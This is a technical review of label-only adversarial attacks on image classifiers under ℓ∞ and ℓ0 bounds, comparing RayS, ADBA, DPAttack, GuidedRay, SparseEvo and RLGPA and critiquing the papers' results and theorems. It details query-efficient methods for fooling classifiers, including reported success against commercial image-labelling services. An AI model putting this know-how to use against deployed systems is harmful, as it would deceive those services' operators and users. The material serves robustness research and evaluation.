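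SurFree's average distance in this comparison is surprisingly large, at above 34 on both networks after 2,000 queries, whereas Maho and colleagues reached 10.22 on ResNet-18 after 1,000. The networks differ, and Xu and colleagues list SurFree and GeoDA as running without dimension reduction, although both normally restrict their random directions to low frequencies. The 13 attacks also don't include Triangle Attack ("TA" in the tables is Tangent Attack). The older ResNet-18 results are therefore still more useful for a budget of 1,000 queries.

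## Fooling rate under an ℓ∞ bound

An ℓ∞ bound allows each coordinate to change by up to ε, independently of the others. The attacker's best choice is therefore often a corner of the cube of allowed images, where every coordinate has changed by exactly ε, up or down.

If the boundary is flat, the best choice is always a corner. Let *n* be the boundary's normal, with ℓ2 length 1, and let *r* be the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. A change δ crosses the boundary when *n* · δ is at least *r*. Inside the cube, *n* · δ is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as *n*ᵢ, so the smallest bound that allows a success is

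$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{r}{\sum_i |n_i|} .$$

If the entries of *n* follow a bell curve, the sum is about 310 for a 224 × 224 colour image. A boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 3 is then 0.0097 away in ℓ∞, or about two and a half of the 255 colour levels. A white-box attacker can get the signs from the gradient and move to the corner in one step, as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does.

A label-only attacker has to guess the signs, but not every guess has to be right. Let *q* be the share of signs that are right, with each coordinate weighted by |*n*ᵢ|. The pattern then crosses the boundary at a change of ε_min / (2*q* − 1) per coordinate. When *q* = 0.6, this change is five times the minimum, or 0.048 in the example.

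Searching only the corners makes a continuous problem discrete, with each candidate a pattern of 150,528 plus and minus signs. Chen and Gu (2020) justify this in *RayS* with the flat-boundary argument and an earlier experiment in which a strong white-box attack mostly ended at corners. A curved boundary can come closest to the original image on a face of the cube, so Wang and colleagues overstate the case when they write that earlier work proved the best solution to be a corner.

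### Common bounds

Papers state ℓ∞ bounds as decimals or as colour levels out of 255. The last column below shows the share of signs that must be right in the example above, where the boundary is flat and an ℓ2 distance of 3 away.

| Bound | Colour levels | Largest ℓ2 size at 224 × 224 | Signs that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 11.6 | 66% |
| 8/255 (0.031) | 8 | 12.2 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 19.4 | 60% |
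| 16/255 (0.063) | 16 | 24.3 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 77.6 | 52% |

The usual bound for label-only attacks is 0.05 on ImageNet and 8/255, sometimes rounded, on CIFAR-10. An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole levels, so a bound of 0.05 allows a change of at most 12 levels, or 0.047. Bounds for handwritten digits are much looser. Wang and colleagues use 0.15 and Shukla and colleagues use 0.3.

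### RayS

RayS starts with a direction that has a plus sign for every coordinate, which brightens the whole image, and measures the distance it can move in this direction before the label changes. It then cuts the list of coordinates into two blocks and flips the signs of one block at a time, keeping a flip if it shortens this distance. After trying both blocks, it cuts the list into four, then eight, and so on.

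Measuring the new distance after every flip would take a binary search, so RayS first sends one query at the current best distance along the new pattern. It runs a binary search only if the label is wrong. If the label is correct, Chen and Gu conclude that the new pattern is no better and drop it, though this could miss a small misclassified region closer to the original image.

In this example, an image has eight coordinates, and the classifier changes its label once the weighted sum of the changes to them reaches 0.54. The weights are 3, 2, 1, 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, and the attacker does not know them. The ℓ∞ bound is 0.05. In the direction with all plus signs, the weights add up to 6, so the boundary is at 0.54 / 6 = 0.090. Each binary search takes ten queries.

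| Pattern tried | Distance checked | Label | New best distance | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − − − − + + + + | 0.090 | Correct | | 1 |
| + + + + − − − − | 0.090 | Wrong | 0.054 | 11 |
| − − + + − − − − | 0.054 | Correct | | 1 |
| + + − − − − − − | 0.054 | Correct | | 1 |
| + + + + + + − − | 0.054 | Correct | | 1 |
| + + + + − − + + | 0.054 | Wrong | 0.045 | 11 |

The attack succeeds after 26 queries, not counting those in the first binary search, even though the sign of the seventh coordinate is still wrong. Running a binary search for all six patterns would have taken 60 queries.

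Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, a simpler version that flips one coordinate at a time ends at a pattern that no single flip can improve. On ImageNet, a single pass over the coordinates takes more than 150,000 queries, so the theorem does not apply to small budgets. The block version needs 510 checks to finish the stages with 2 to 256 blocks, and another 512 for the next stage. With 1,000 queries, it therefore never flips fewer than 294 coordinates at once, even if it runs no binary searches after the first. Like the subspace attacks, it searches only coarse changes when the budget is small.

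RayS can also expose weaknesses that white-box tests miss. On several defended classifiers, Chen and Gu found lower robust accuracy with RayS than with PGD, a standard white-box attack that repeats small gradient steps. The largest difference was 28 percentage points.

### ADBA

ADBA creates two new patterns from the current one by flipping a different one of two neighbouring blocks in each. It then compares the two, starting at the current distance. If the classifier labels both correctly at that distance, ADBA keeps the old pattern. Otherwise, it adopts the winner of the comparison.

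Starting from a distance of 0.090 in the eight-coordinate example, ADBA would reach RayS's final pattern in six queries. Its recorded distance would still be 0.090, because at most one label in each pair would be wrong and it would never need to try a shorter distance. ADBA stops only when the recorded distance is within the bound, so it would keep searching even though a query at 0.05 would succeed.

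ADBA also doesn't check whether the winner of a pair is better than the old pattern. When Wang and colleagues added this check, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 769 to 843 and the fooling rate fell from 97.9% to 97.1%.

A variant called ADBA-md chooses each test distance using the median of an estimated distribution of boundary distances, rather than by halving the current distance. With the published parameters, the first shorter distance it tries is about 73% of the current one. ADBA-md needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison on the six networks, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for plain ADBA.

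The theory behind the median assumes that the boundary distances of the two patterns are independent and have the same distribution. Wang and colleagues support the second assumption by citing a statistical test with a p-value below 0.000001. They misread the result, since such a small p-value is strong evidence that the distributions differ. The measured savings do not depend on the test.

The main comparison used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per network, ε = 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries for each untargeted attack. Each cell gives the fooling rate, with the average number of queries in brackets.

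| Network | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | ADBA-md |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 25.1% (1,473) | 42.5% (2,575) | 29.5% (589) | 100% (470) | 100% (237) | 100% (198) |
| ResNet-50 | 9.2% (2,097) | 22.5% (3,042) | 12.7% (1,220) | 98.8% (1,244) | 99.1% (794) | 99.5% (686) |
| Inception-v3 | 18.1% (2,214) | 35.0% (2,253) | 21.9% (734) | 98.8% (672) | 99.8% (449) | 99.8% (377) |
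| ViT-B/32 | 16.2% (3,292) | 30.8% (3,499) | 18.8% (997) | 98.8% (1,005) | 98.9% (694) | 99.7% (629) |
| DenseNet-161 | 12.9% (3,374) | 25.2% (3,944) | 16.1% (1,891) | 99.1% (734) | 99.2% (486) | 99.7% (458) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 10.8% (2,825) | 17.6% (3,032) | 13.9% (1,728) | 99.8% (670) | 99.7% (361) | 99.8% (311) |

The averages must cover only successful attacks, because OPT's failures on ResNet-50 would otherwise push its average above 9,000. RayS on DenseNet-161 and HopSkipJump on Inception-v3 have the same average (733.6) and median (358), which may be a copying error.

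With 10,000 queries, RayS and both versions of ADBA succeed on almost every image, so their fooling rates hardly differ. At 1,000 queries, Wang and colleagues report fooling rates of about 90% for the two versions of ADBA, about 80% for RayS and less than 30% for the other attacks. On ResNet-50, the median successful attack took 273 queries with ADBA-md and 721 with RayS.

HopSkipJump did much worse in this comparison than in its designers' own tests. They reported a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.057 on ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries, which is hard to reconcile with a fooling rate of 12.7% after 10,000. One possible explanation is that the comparison ran the ℓ2 version and measured its output in ℓ∞.

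On smaller images, Wang and colleagues compared only RayS and ADBA. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, RayS reached a fooling rate of 99.8% with an average of 813 queries, and ADBA-md reached 99.9% with 482. On MNIST both reached 97.0%, RayS with an average of 697 queries and ADBA-md with 505.

### DPAttack

RayS and ADBA both start by brightening every pixel equally, which is a poor guess. DPAttack, the untargeted attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026), builds its starting pattern from the photograph's statistics, without using any queries. It cuts the photograph into small squares, splits each square into frequencies as JPEG compression does, and measures how much each frequency varies from square to square. It then draws random noise with the same variation and keeps only the signs.

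ADBA's search cuts the coordinates into equal blocks, which may split a run of equal signs in the starting pattern. DPAttack keeps each run together and flips whole runs or groups of runs. When one of a pair of patterns succeeds and the other fails, DPAttack also stores the successful one and compares it with later patterns.

The table gives fooling rates in per cent for ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, with 200 photographs. The fixed version of DPAttack uses the square size that worked best on average across the budgets, and its query counts exclude the queries used to find that size. The adaptive version chooses a size for each image, which takes about 15 queries.

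| Queries | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed | DPAttack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 20.5 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 37.0 | – |
| 50 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| 200 | 17.5 | 51.0 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 75.0 |
| 500 | 20.5 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 97.5 |

The adaptive version's fooling rate is 32.5 percentage points higher than ADBA's at 50 queries but only 4 points higher at 1,000, and a 4-point gap is about the margin of error for two separate samples of this size. The rates at different budgets probably come from different images. In a similar test on a CLIP model, RayS's fooling rate fell from 96.5% at 30,000 queries to 95.5% at 40,000. RayS makes no random choices, so its rate should not fall with more queries on the same images.

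RayS and ADBA also did better in the newer comparison than in the earlier test by Wang and colleagues at the same bound. With 5,000 queries allowed, RayS needed a median of 263 queries and ADBA 102, compared with 721 and 332 in the earlier test. Wang and colleagues attacked a later, retrained set of ResNet-50 weights. If the newer comparison used the original weights, the two tests were run on different models, both called ResNet-50.

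DPAttack's start and search work best together. On a vision transformer with 500 queries, ADBA's search reached a fooling rate of 75.5% from the uniform start and 77.0% from DPAttack's start, while DPAttack's search reached 85.5% from its own start. On a WideResNet trained to resist attacks, DPAttack's start lowered the fooling rate of ADBA's search from 45.0% to 37.0%, while DPAttack's own search reached 50.5%.

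### The five theorems behind DPAttack

The first theorem concerns random sign patterns. For any fixed direction in *d* dimensions, at least one of *m* independently drawn patterns has a cosine of at least *c* with that direction, with probability at least 1 − η, provided that

$$m \ge \ln(1/\eta)\, e^{C d c^2}$$

for some constant *C* ≥ 1. With *C* = 1, a 50% chance of reaching a cosine of just 0.1 takes about 1.5 × 10¹³ patterns for a CIFAR-10 image. For a 224 × 224 image it takes more than 10⁶⁵⁰. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* applies this result to the version of RayS that flips one coordinate at a time, but that version does not draw its patterns independently.

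The second theorem covers the block version of RayS. It assumes regularity conditions on the classifier and a limit *G* on the size of every gradient entry. The number of right signs minus the number of wrong ones is then at least

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla L \rVert_1}{G}\,(1-\varpi),$$

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the classifier's error, ‖∇*L*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and ϖ adds up how far each round's choice of block fell short of the best. The theorem doesn't show that ϖ is small. Even with ϖ = 0 the guarantee can be weak. If the average gradient entry is a twentieth of *G*, the theorem guarantees only that 52.5% of the signs are right.

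According to the third theorem, DPAttack's starting pattern agrees with the gradient's signs more often than chance on average. The theorem assumes that the starting noise correlates positively with a substitute gradient, and that this substitute is close enough to the real one. The first assumption fails because the attack draws its noise without access to the gradient, so a pattern and its opposite are equally likely, and the average agreement is no better than chance. The starting pattern's measured advantage therefore needs another explanation. One possibility is that smooth patterns have larger effects whatever their signs.

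By the fourth theorem, a search that follows the runs of the starting pattern finds, on average, at least as many correct signs as one that uses equal blocks, after any number of queries. The proof assumes that the gradient's signs form coherent patches and that the starting pattern already agrees weakly with them.

The last theorem bounds the number of steps needed to recover all the signs, under the same assumptions. For a patch of size |*B*|, cutting equal blocks takes at least on the order of log₂(*d*/|*B*|) steps. Following the runs takes at most on the order of γ steps, where γ is the number of runs that overlap the patch. In measurements on convolutional networks, patches among the largest gradient entries had an average size of about 1, and γ was close to 1. These results support the method only weakly, because a patch of one coordinate lies in exactly one run whatever the starting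 pattern, and patches that small are hardly coherent.

None of the five theorems gives a fooling rate for a stated bound and number of queries, so the case for DPAttack at small budgets depends on the experiments.

### GuidedRay and targeted attacks

RayS does badly at targeted attacks because brightening an image and flipping large blocks rarely produces the target class. *GuidedRay* (September 2026) changes how RayS starts but keeps its search. The attacker takes a reference image of the target class and adds noise, rotates it, crops it or alters its colours. The signs of the differences between the altered image and the original form a candidate pattern. The attacker uses one query to test this pattern at a distance equal to the root-mean-square difference between the two images. If the classifier returns the target class, the attacker continues with RayS's search. Otherwise, the attacker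 tries another candidate.

The comparison used 1,000 trials per dataset and gave every attack except RayS the same reference image. Bounce is another label-only attack. The figures are targeted success rates in per cent.

| Target and bound | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | RayS | 5.2 | 14.1 | 32.3 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Bounce | 3.7 | 10.8 | 41.5 | 69.5 |
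| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | GuidedRay, 1 reference | 14.4 | 31.3 | 69.5 | 81.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | RayS | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | HopSkipJump | 15.0 | 18.3 | 25.5 | 35.5 |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | GuidedRay, 1 reference | 17.1 | 24.6 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | GuidedRay, 30 references | 36.2 | 50.9 | 71.3 | 77.4 |

The ImageNet bound of 0.2 is four times the usual 0.05, so these rates do not measure how well GuidedRay works at the usual bound. The number of reference images affects the fooling rate more than the choice of attack does. With 500 queries, GuidedRay with one reference image is 2.1 points ahead of HopSkipJump, a difference within sampling error, but using 30 reference images more than doubles GuidedRay's rate.

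Some of the figures for the starting step conflict. On ImageNet, a scan of 200 distances along each pattern found the target class for 10.1% of patterns made from a target-class image. In another experiment, the one-query test reportedly accepted 47.2% of such patterns, but a test at a single distance should not succeed far more often than a scan of 200. At the higher rate, finding a starting point would also take only about two queries, yet GuidedRay found one for only 42.0% of images within 10,000 queries.

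GuidedRay also has an untargeted version, which adds noise to the original image and needs no reference. On ImageNet at ε = 0.03, it matched RayS's fooling rate of 67.6% after 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, it reached 28.5%, compared with 23.0% for RayS.

### Fooling a classifier without feedback

As under ℓ2, the choice of ε can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports results at two bounds for four commercial image-labelling services.

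| Service | ADBA, 0.05 | ADBA, 0.1 | DPAttack (fixed), 0.05 | DPAttack (fixed), 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Google | 53% | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| Tencent | 33% | 56% | 67% | 100% |
| Baidu | 65% | 80% | 88% | 98% |

Doubling the ℓ∞ bound raised ADBA's fooling rate by 15 to 23 percentage points. On Tencent's service, doubling the bound raised DPAttack's rate by 33 points, about as much as switching from ADBA to DPAttack did at the lower bound.

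At a loose bound, a starting pattern can succeed before the attacker has learned anything from the classifier. The same paper measured how far an image had to move along each of several starting patterns before ResNet-50 changed its label, with no search over directions.

| Starting pattern | Average ℓ∞ distance | Median ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| RayS's start | 0.518 | 0.533 |
| Uniform random noise | 0.315 | 0.318 |
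| Coloured squares | 0.091 | 0.083 |
| Stripes of alternating sign | 0.108 | 0.072 |
| DPAttack's image-based noise | 0.078 | 0.069 |

The stripes are the same for every photograph and use no information about the classifier, yet they fool it on half the images at ε = 0.072. At ε = 0.1, the stripes and the coloured squares would each fool it on more than half.

Blocks work better than pixel noise because neighbouring entries of the normal *n* tend to have the same sign, so their effects add up within a block. If the attacker divides *d* coordinates into *m* equal blocks and gives each a random sign, the typical effect is ρ√(*d*/*m*) times that of pixel noise at the same ε, where ρ is the length of the part of *n* that is constant within blocks. With 16 coordinates per block and ρ = 0.5, about the value Li and colleagues measured for smooth patterns, the effect doubles. The block pattern may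 point away from the boundary as easily as towards it, but an untargeted attacker can try the opposite pattern with one more query. A large ε also moves the image far beyond the region where the boundary is roughly flat, and strong blocks may hide or imitate real edges and textures.

A fooling rate under an ℓ∞ bound therefore needs a no-feedback baseline. The evaluator draws random patterns of the same kind as the attack's, without using the classifier's earlier answers, and applies each at the full ε. An image counts as fooled if any pattern makes the classifier mislabel it. The images, bound and query budget must match those of the attack, because the chance of success rises quickly with repeated guesses. If each pattern has a 2% chance of fooling the classifier on a given image, at least one of ten patterns succeeds 18% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeds 87% of the time.

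Bayes Attack, whose ℓ∞ changes are also blocks of colour, should be compared with this baseline, as should DPAttack. The fixed version of DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 37.0% of images within ten queries, which give it little chance to learn from the classifier's answers. In the same comparison, HopSkipJump did not reach that rate with 5,000 queries. By 1,000 queries DPAttack's rate had risen to 95.5%, but without a baseline at that budget, one cannot tell how much of the rise a thousand random patterns would also have achieved.

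## Fooling rate under an ℓ0 bound

An ℓ0 bound limits how many values an attacker may change, but not how much each one may change. The attacker must choose which values to change, and there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to pick 50 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022) point out in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* that finding the smallest set of pixels that fools a network is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

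If the boundary were flat and the attacker knew its normal *n*, finding the fewest coordinates to change would be easy. Changing coordinate *i* by *m*ᵢ, the most the valid range allows, moves the image |*n*ᵢ|*m*ᵢ towards the boundary. The attacker would rank the coordinates by this product and change them in order, largest first, until the image crossed the boundary. Suppose the boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 3, the entries of *n* follow a bell curve, and every coordinate can move by 0.5. Changing the top 750 coordinates, 0.5% of the total, is then enough. An attacker who picked coordinates at random would need about 2,900, even if every change were in the right direction.

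An attacker who sees only labels learns very little about this ranking. In the example, changing even the best single coordinate covers only about 0.2% of the distance to the boundary, so testing any one coordinate leaves the label the same. With scores, the same test is informative but takes many queries. Croce and Hein (2019) introduced CornerSearch, a score-based attack, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. It tries every pixel in eight extreme colours, which takes 401,408 queries on a 224 × 224 image before it combines any changes.

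Changes to a few pixels can still be easy to see. Croce and Hein show an image with 0.04% of its pixels changed, and the altered pixels stand out because their colours differ sharply from their surroundings. When they adjusted only the brightness of pixels in areas that already varied, changes to 2.7% of the pixels were hard to notice. They compare ordinary ℓ0 changes to failed camera pixels, a sticker on an object or dirt on a windshield.

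### Pixels or coordinates

Like Carlini and Wagner, Croce and Hein count a pixel once however many of its channels change:

$$\text{pixels changed} = \sum_{p} \max_{c} \mathbf{1}\left[\delta_{p,c} \neq 0\right]$$

Here *p* runs over the pixels and *c* over the three colour channels. Replacing the maximum with a sum counts coordinates instead of pixels. Changing one channel of 300 pixels in a 224 × 224 image alters 0.2% of the coordinates but 0.6% of the pixels. Changing all three channels of those pixels alters 0.6% of both.

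Whether a bound on pixels is looser than a bound on coordinates depends on whether the paper states it as a count or a percentage. A limit of 50 pixels is looser than a limit of 50 coordinates, because 50 pixels contain 150 coordinates in an RGB image. But a limit of 1% of the coordinates is looser than a limit of 1% of the pixels, because changing 1% of the coordinates can affect up to 3% of the pixels.

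Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, ran the same score-based attack under both limits and warned that the two are not directly comparable. The table gives robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy and so includes errors the classifier made before the attack. The two CIFAR-10 networks were trained against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

| Target | Limit | Limit counts pixels | Limit counts coordinates |
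|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 50 | 98.2% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks | 24 | 85.7% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | 24 | 81.0% | 38.3% |

On the last network, the choice of unit moves the result by almost 43 percentage points.

### Pointwise

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Pointwise attack. The attack adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the classifier mislabels the image. It then restores the changed pixels one at a time, undoing any restoration that makes the label correct again. It stops when it cannot restore any more pixels.

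The final set of changed pixels may not be the smallest possible. Suppose three changed pixels push the classifier towards a wrong label by 5, 3 and 3 units, and the label is wrong whenever the total is at least 5. If Pointwise restores the strongest pixel first, the total falls to 6 and the label stays wrong. Restoring either of the others would then correct the label, so the attack ends with two changed pixels, although the strongest alone would have been enough. The result depends on the order in which pixels are restored, which is a reason to run the attack several times. Schott and colleagues ran it ten times.

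They tested it on MNIST, whose greyscale images have 784 pixels with one value each, so counting changed pixels and counting changed values give the same number. Their bound was 12 pixels, or 1.5% of the image. The fooling rates below are converted from their accuracy figures.

| Classifier | Median pixels changed, noise alone | Median, Pointwise | Fooling rate at 12 pixels, noise alone | Fooling rate, Pointwise |
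|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44 | 9 | 8% | 81% |
| Network trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 13.5 | 4 | 43% | 100% |
| ABS | 182.5 | 22 | 4% | 21% |

ABS, Schott and colleagues' defence, models what each digit looks like and picks the digit that best explains the image. The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 88% accuracy at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 but was the easiest to fool under ℓ0, so the fooling rate under one norm can be a poor predictor of the rate under another. The rate also depends on the exact bound. For the ordinary network, it would be about 50% at 9 pixels and is 81% at 12.

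Schott and colleagues do not limit the attack to a small number of queries. One pass over an MNIST image takes at most 784 queries, which is manageable, but a pass over a colour ImageNet image can take up to 150,528 if the attack restores each coordinate separately.

### SparseEvo

Vo and colleagues designed SparseEvo to restore many pixels with one query. The attacker keeps a set of masks, each with one entry per pixel. A 1 means the pixel takes its colour from a misclassified starting image, and a 0 means it keeps its original colour.

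1. Choose the starting image. For a targeted attack this is a photograph of the target class, and for an untargeted one it is the original with salt-and-pepper noise.
2. Create several masks by restoring a few random pixels in each, and keep only those that still give a wrong label (or the target label, in a targeted attack).
3. Take the best mask and two others. Mix the two others by drawing each entry from one or the other at random. In the best mask, restore every pixel that the mix restores, and then a few more at random.
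4. Query the resulting image. If it still has the required label and is closer to the original than the worst mask's image, replace the worst mask with the new one. Return to step 3.

Suppose the best mask for a six-pixel image is 111011, and the other two are 101111 and 110111. Mixing those two could give 100111, and combining the result with the best mask gives 100011. One query then tests at once three restorations that had each worked separately.

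SparseEvo measures closeness in ℓ2, even though it is designed to keep ℓ0 small. Vo and colleagues found that ℓ2 worked better than ℓ1. They also tried reducing the changes made by dense attacks such as HopSkipJump to a few pixels, but found this ineffective.

The SparseEvo experiments included untargeted and targeted attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images, all correctly classified. In the targeted tests, each CIFAR-10 image had nine target classes and each ImageNet image had five. On ResNet-50, untargeted SparseEvo with 1,000 queries had a higher success rate than Pointwise with 5,000. With 5,000 queries, its success rate matched that of PGD₀, a white-box attack that takes gradient steps and keeps only a limited number of pixel changes. Targeted SparseEvo needed about 20,000 queries to match PGD₀. In one example, changing 78 of 50,176 pixels made a classifier label a traffic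 light as a street sign.

SparseEvo gives each pixel either its original colour or its colour in the starting image, so it cannot find a smaller set of changes that would need other colours. Starting from salt-and-pepper noise avoids much of this problem because the noise supplies extreme values, which may be why Vo and colleagues found it more effective than other noise for untargeted attacks.

### Why erasing changes takes so many queries

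A targeted attack that starts from a photograph of another class begins with nearly every coordinate different from the original. To meet an ℓ0 bound of 1%, it has to restore about 99% of them. Restoring one coordinate per query would still leave 87% changed after 20,000 queries on an ImageNet image.

Restoring larger groups is faster but fails more often. Suppose *L* coordinates are still changed and *s* of them are essential, meaning that restoring any one of them loses the wrong label. A random group of *g* coordinates avoids all the essential ones with a probability of about (1 − *g*/*L*)ˢ. The expected number restored per query is therefore

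$$g\left(1-\frac{g}{L}\right)^{s},$$

which is largest at *g* = *L*/(*s* + 1). Even at this best group size, only about 37% of queries succeed. The group must also shrink as the attack proceeds, because it is a fixed fraction of a falling *L*.

Reducing the share of changed coordinates from 100% to 5% takes about 250 queries for a CIFAR-10 image with 30 essential coordinates. Reducing it to 1% takes about 6,300 queries for an ImageNet image with 500. These figures are only a rough guide, because real classifiers have no fixed list of essential coordinates and an attacker would not know its length. Untargeted attacks can meet tight bounds much sooner by starting from salt-and-pepper noise, which may change far fewer coordinates.

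### RLGPA

RLGPA uses a learned schedule to choose the size and order of the groups it restores (Zhou, He and colleagues, *RLGPA*, 2026 preprint). The figures here are its designers' own.

The attack starts from a misclassified image and restores coordinates in groups, with one query per group. It keeps a restoration only if the label stays wrong or, in a targeted attack, stays the target class. A small neural network chooses among seven combinations of group size and order, based on the progress so far, recent successes and the remaining budget. Each group contains about 0.4%, 0.2% or 0.1% of the coordinates that still differ from the original image. The attack can restore the smallest changes first, try random groups in order of their average change, or favour coordinates whose earlier tests succeeded. After at most 32 queries, it forms new groups and the network chooses again. The network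 is trained by reinforcement learning, so it becomes more likely to choose combinations that restored many coordinates in similar situations.

Zhou and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images for each type of attack. They state bounds as sparsity, the fraction of coordinates changed, so 0.01 means 1%. The table gives success rates in per cent, with ResNet-18 as the CIFAR-10 target.

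| Target | Goal | Sparsity | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 0.05 | 200 | 91.0 | 85.0 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 0.05 | 500 | 96.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 0.05 | 2,000 | 11.0 | 95.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted | 0.01 | 2,000 | 0 | 25 | 61 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 0.01 | 2,000 | 68.0 | 87.0 | 96.0 |
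| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 0.001 | 2,000 | – | 21.0 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Targeted | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 45.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Targeted | 0.01 | 20,000 | 0.0 | 71.5 | 88.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Targeted | 0.005 | 20,000 | – | 29.0 | 75.5 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | Untargeted | 0.005 | 2,000 | – | 74.0 | 51.5 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | Targeted | 0.005 | 20,000 | – | 15.5 | 73.0 |

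RLGPA does best at tight bounds with the full budget. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, SparseEvo is far ahead in the targeted test because RLGPA's group sizes limit how many pixels it can restore at once, while SparseEvo has no such limit. Even if RLGPA always chose the largest groups and every restoration succeeded, it would need almost 600 queries to reduce the share of perturbed coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image from 100% to 5%. Getting to 1% on ImageNet would take a little over 1,000. At 200 queries in the untargeted test, RLGPA's two-point lead over Pointwise is well within sampling error for 100 images.

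Larger groups might help on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, raising the middle group size from 0.2% to 1% increased targeted success at a sparsity of 0.01 from 59% to 63%, though the paired comparison of final sizes was not statistically significant. The same increase hurt on ResNet-50, where the median sparsity after 20,000 queries was 0.020, compared with 0.003 for the default. This pattern matches the calculation with essential coordinates, in which smaller groups work better when more coordinates are essential.

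The targeted comparison with SparseEvo also depends on whether changes are counted in coordinates or pixels. Zhou and colleagues count coordinates and note that the share of pixels is the same when all three channels use one mask. SparseEvo uses one mask, but RLGPA can restore one channel of a pixel and leave the others changed. Its 75.5% success rate on ResNet-50 comes from changing 0.5% of the coordinates, which could affect up to 1.5% of the pixels. SparseEvo already succeeds on 71.5% of images when it changes 1% of the pixels, so in the worst case RLGPA's lead falls from 46.5 points to 4 or less.

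The worst case is plausible, because 0.5% of the coordinates would touch 1.49% of the pixels if the remaining changes were scattered at random. However, changes to several channels of an important pixel may well remain together, which would lower the pixel count. RLGPA's untargeted lead on ResNet-50 is more certain. After 5,000 queries, its median change covers 0.04% of the coordinates, or at most 0.12% of the pixels, compared with 0.23% for SparseEvo.

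SparseEvo may also have underperformed in the newer test. Vo and colleagues found that it matched PGD₀ on ResNet-50 in untargeted attacks with 5,000 queries, but in the newer test it reached 72.0% at a sparsity of 0.005, while PGD₀ reached 100%. Either PGD₀ was stronger this time or SparseEvo was weaker. *BlackboxBench* has no ℓ0 setting that could serve as a neutral test, and the literature on sparse label-only attacks is small. *SegPAR* (2026), which attacks models that label every pixel of an image, had to adapt attacks from image classification for comparison.

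### What RLGPA learns from earlier images

RLGPA keeps its network from one image to the next, so later attacks benefit from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues measured this on 20 held-out CIFAR-10 images, with learning switched off. With an untrained network, the median targeted attack ended with 165 coordinates changed. After training on 40 other images, it ended with 23, and the result improved on all 20 images. The success rate at a sparsity of 0.01 rose from 20% to 60%, and to 65% after 120 training images.

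The usual query count leaves out the queries used for this training. Forty attacks of 2,000 queries each add up to 80,000 queries, far more than the budget for the image being attacked. For someone with a single image to attack, the relevant result is for a network that starts afresh on every image. In a test on 100 images with 2,000 queries each, the success rate at a sparsity of 0.01 was 21% with a fresh network for each image and 59% when the network carried over between images. SparseEvo reached 25% in the main comparison.

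A simple fixed rule did almost as well as the trained network. The rule always favours coordinates that have worked well so far on the current image, and it uses middle-sized groups. Its fooling rate was 57%, which was not significantly different from the network's in the paired test (*p* = 0.85). The rule needs no training on other images, though Zhou and colleagues identified it as the strongest fixed choice only after testing.

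Choosing among the seven options at random gave a fooling rate of 46%, significantly worse than the trained network's 59% but more than twice the untrained network's 21%. An untrained network is therefore a poor baseline, because it can keep making the same bad choice. Much of the improvement from 21% to 59% comes from avoiding that choice.

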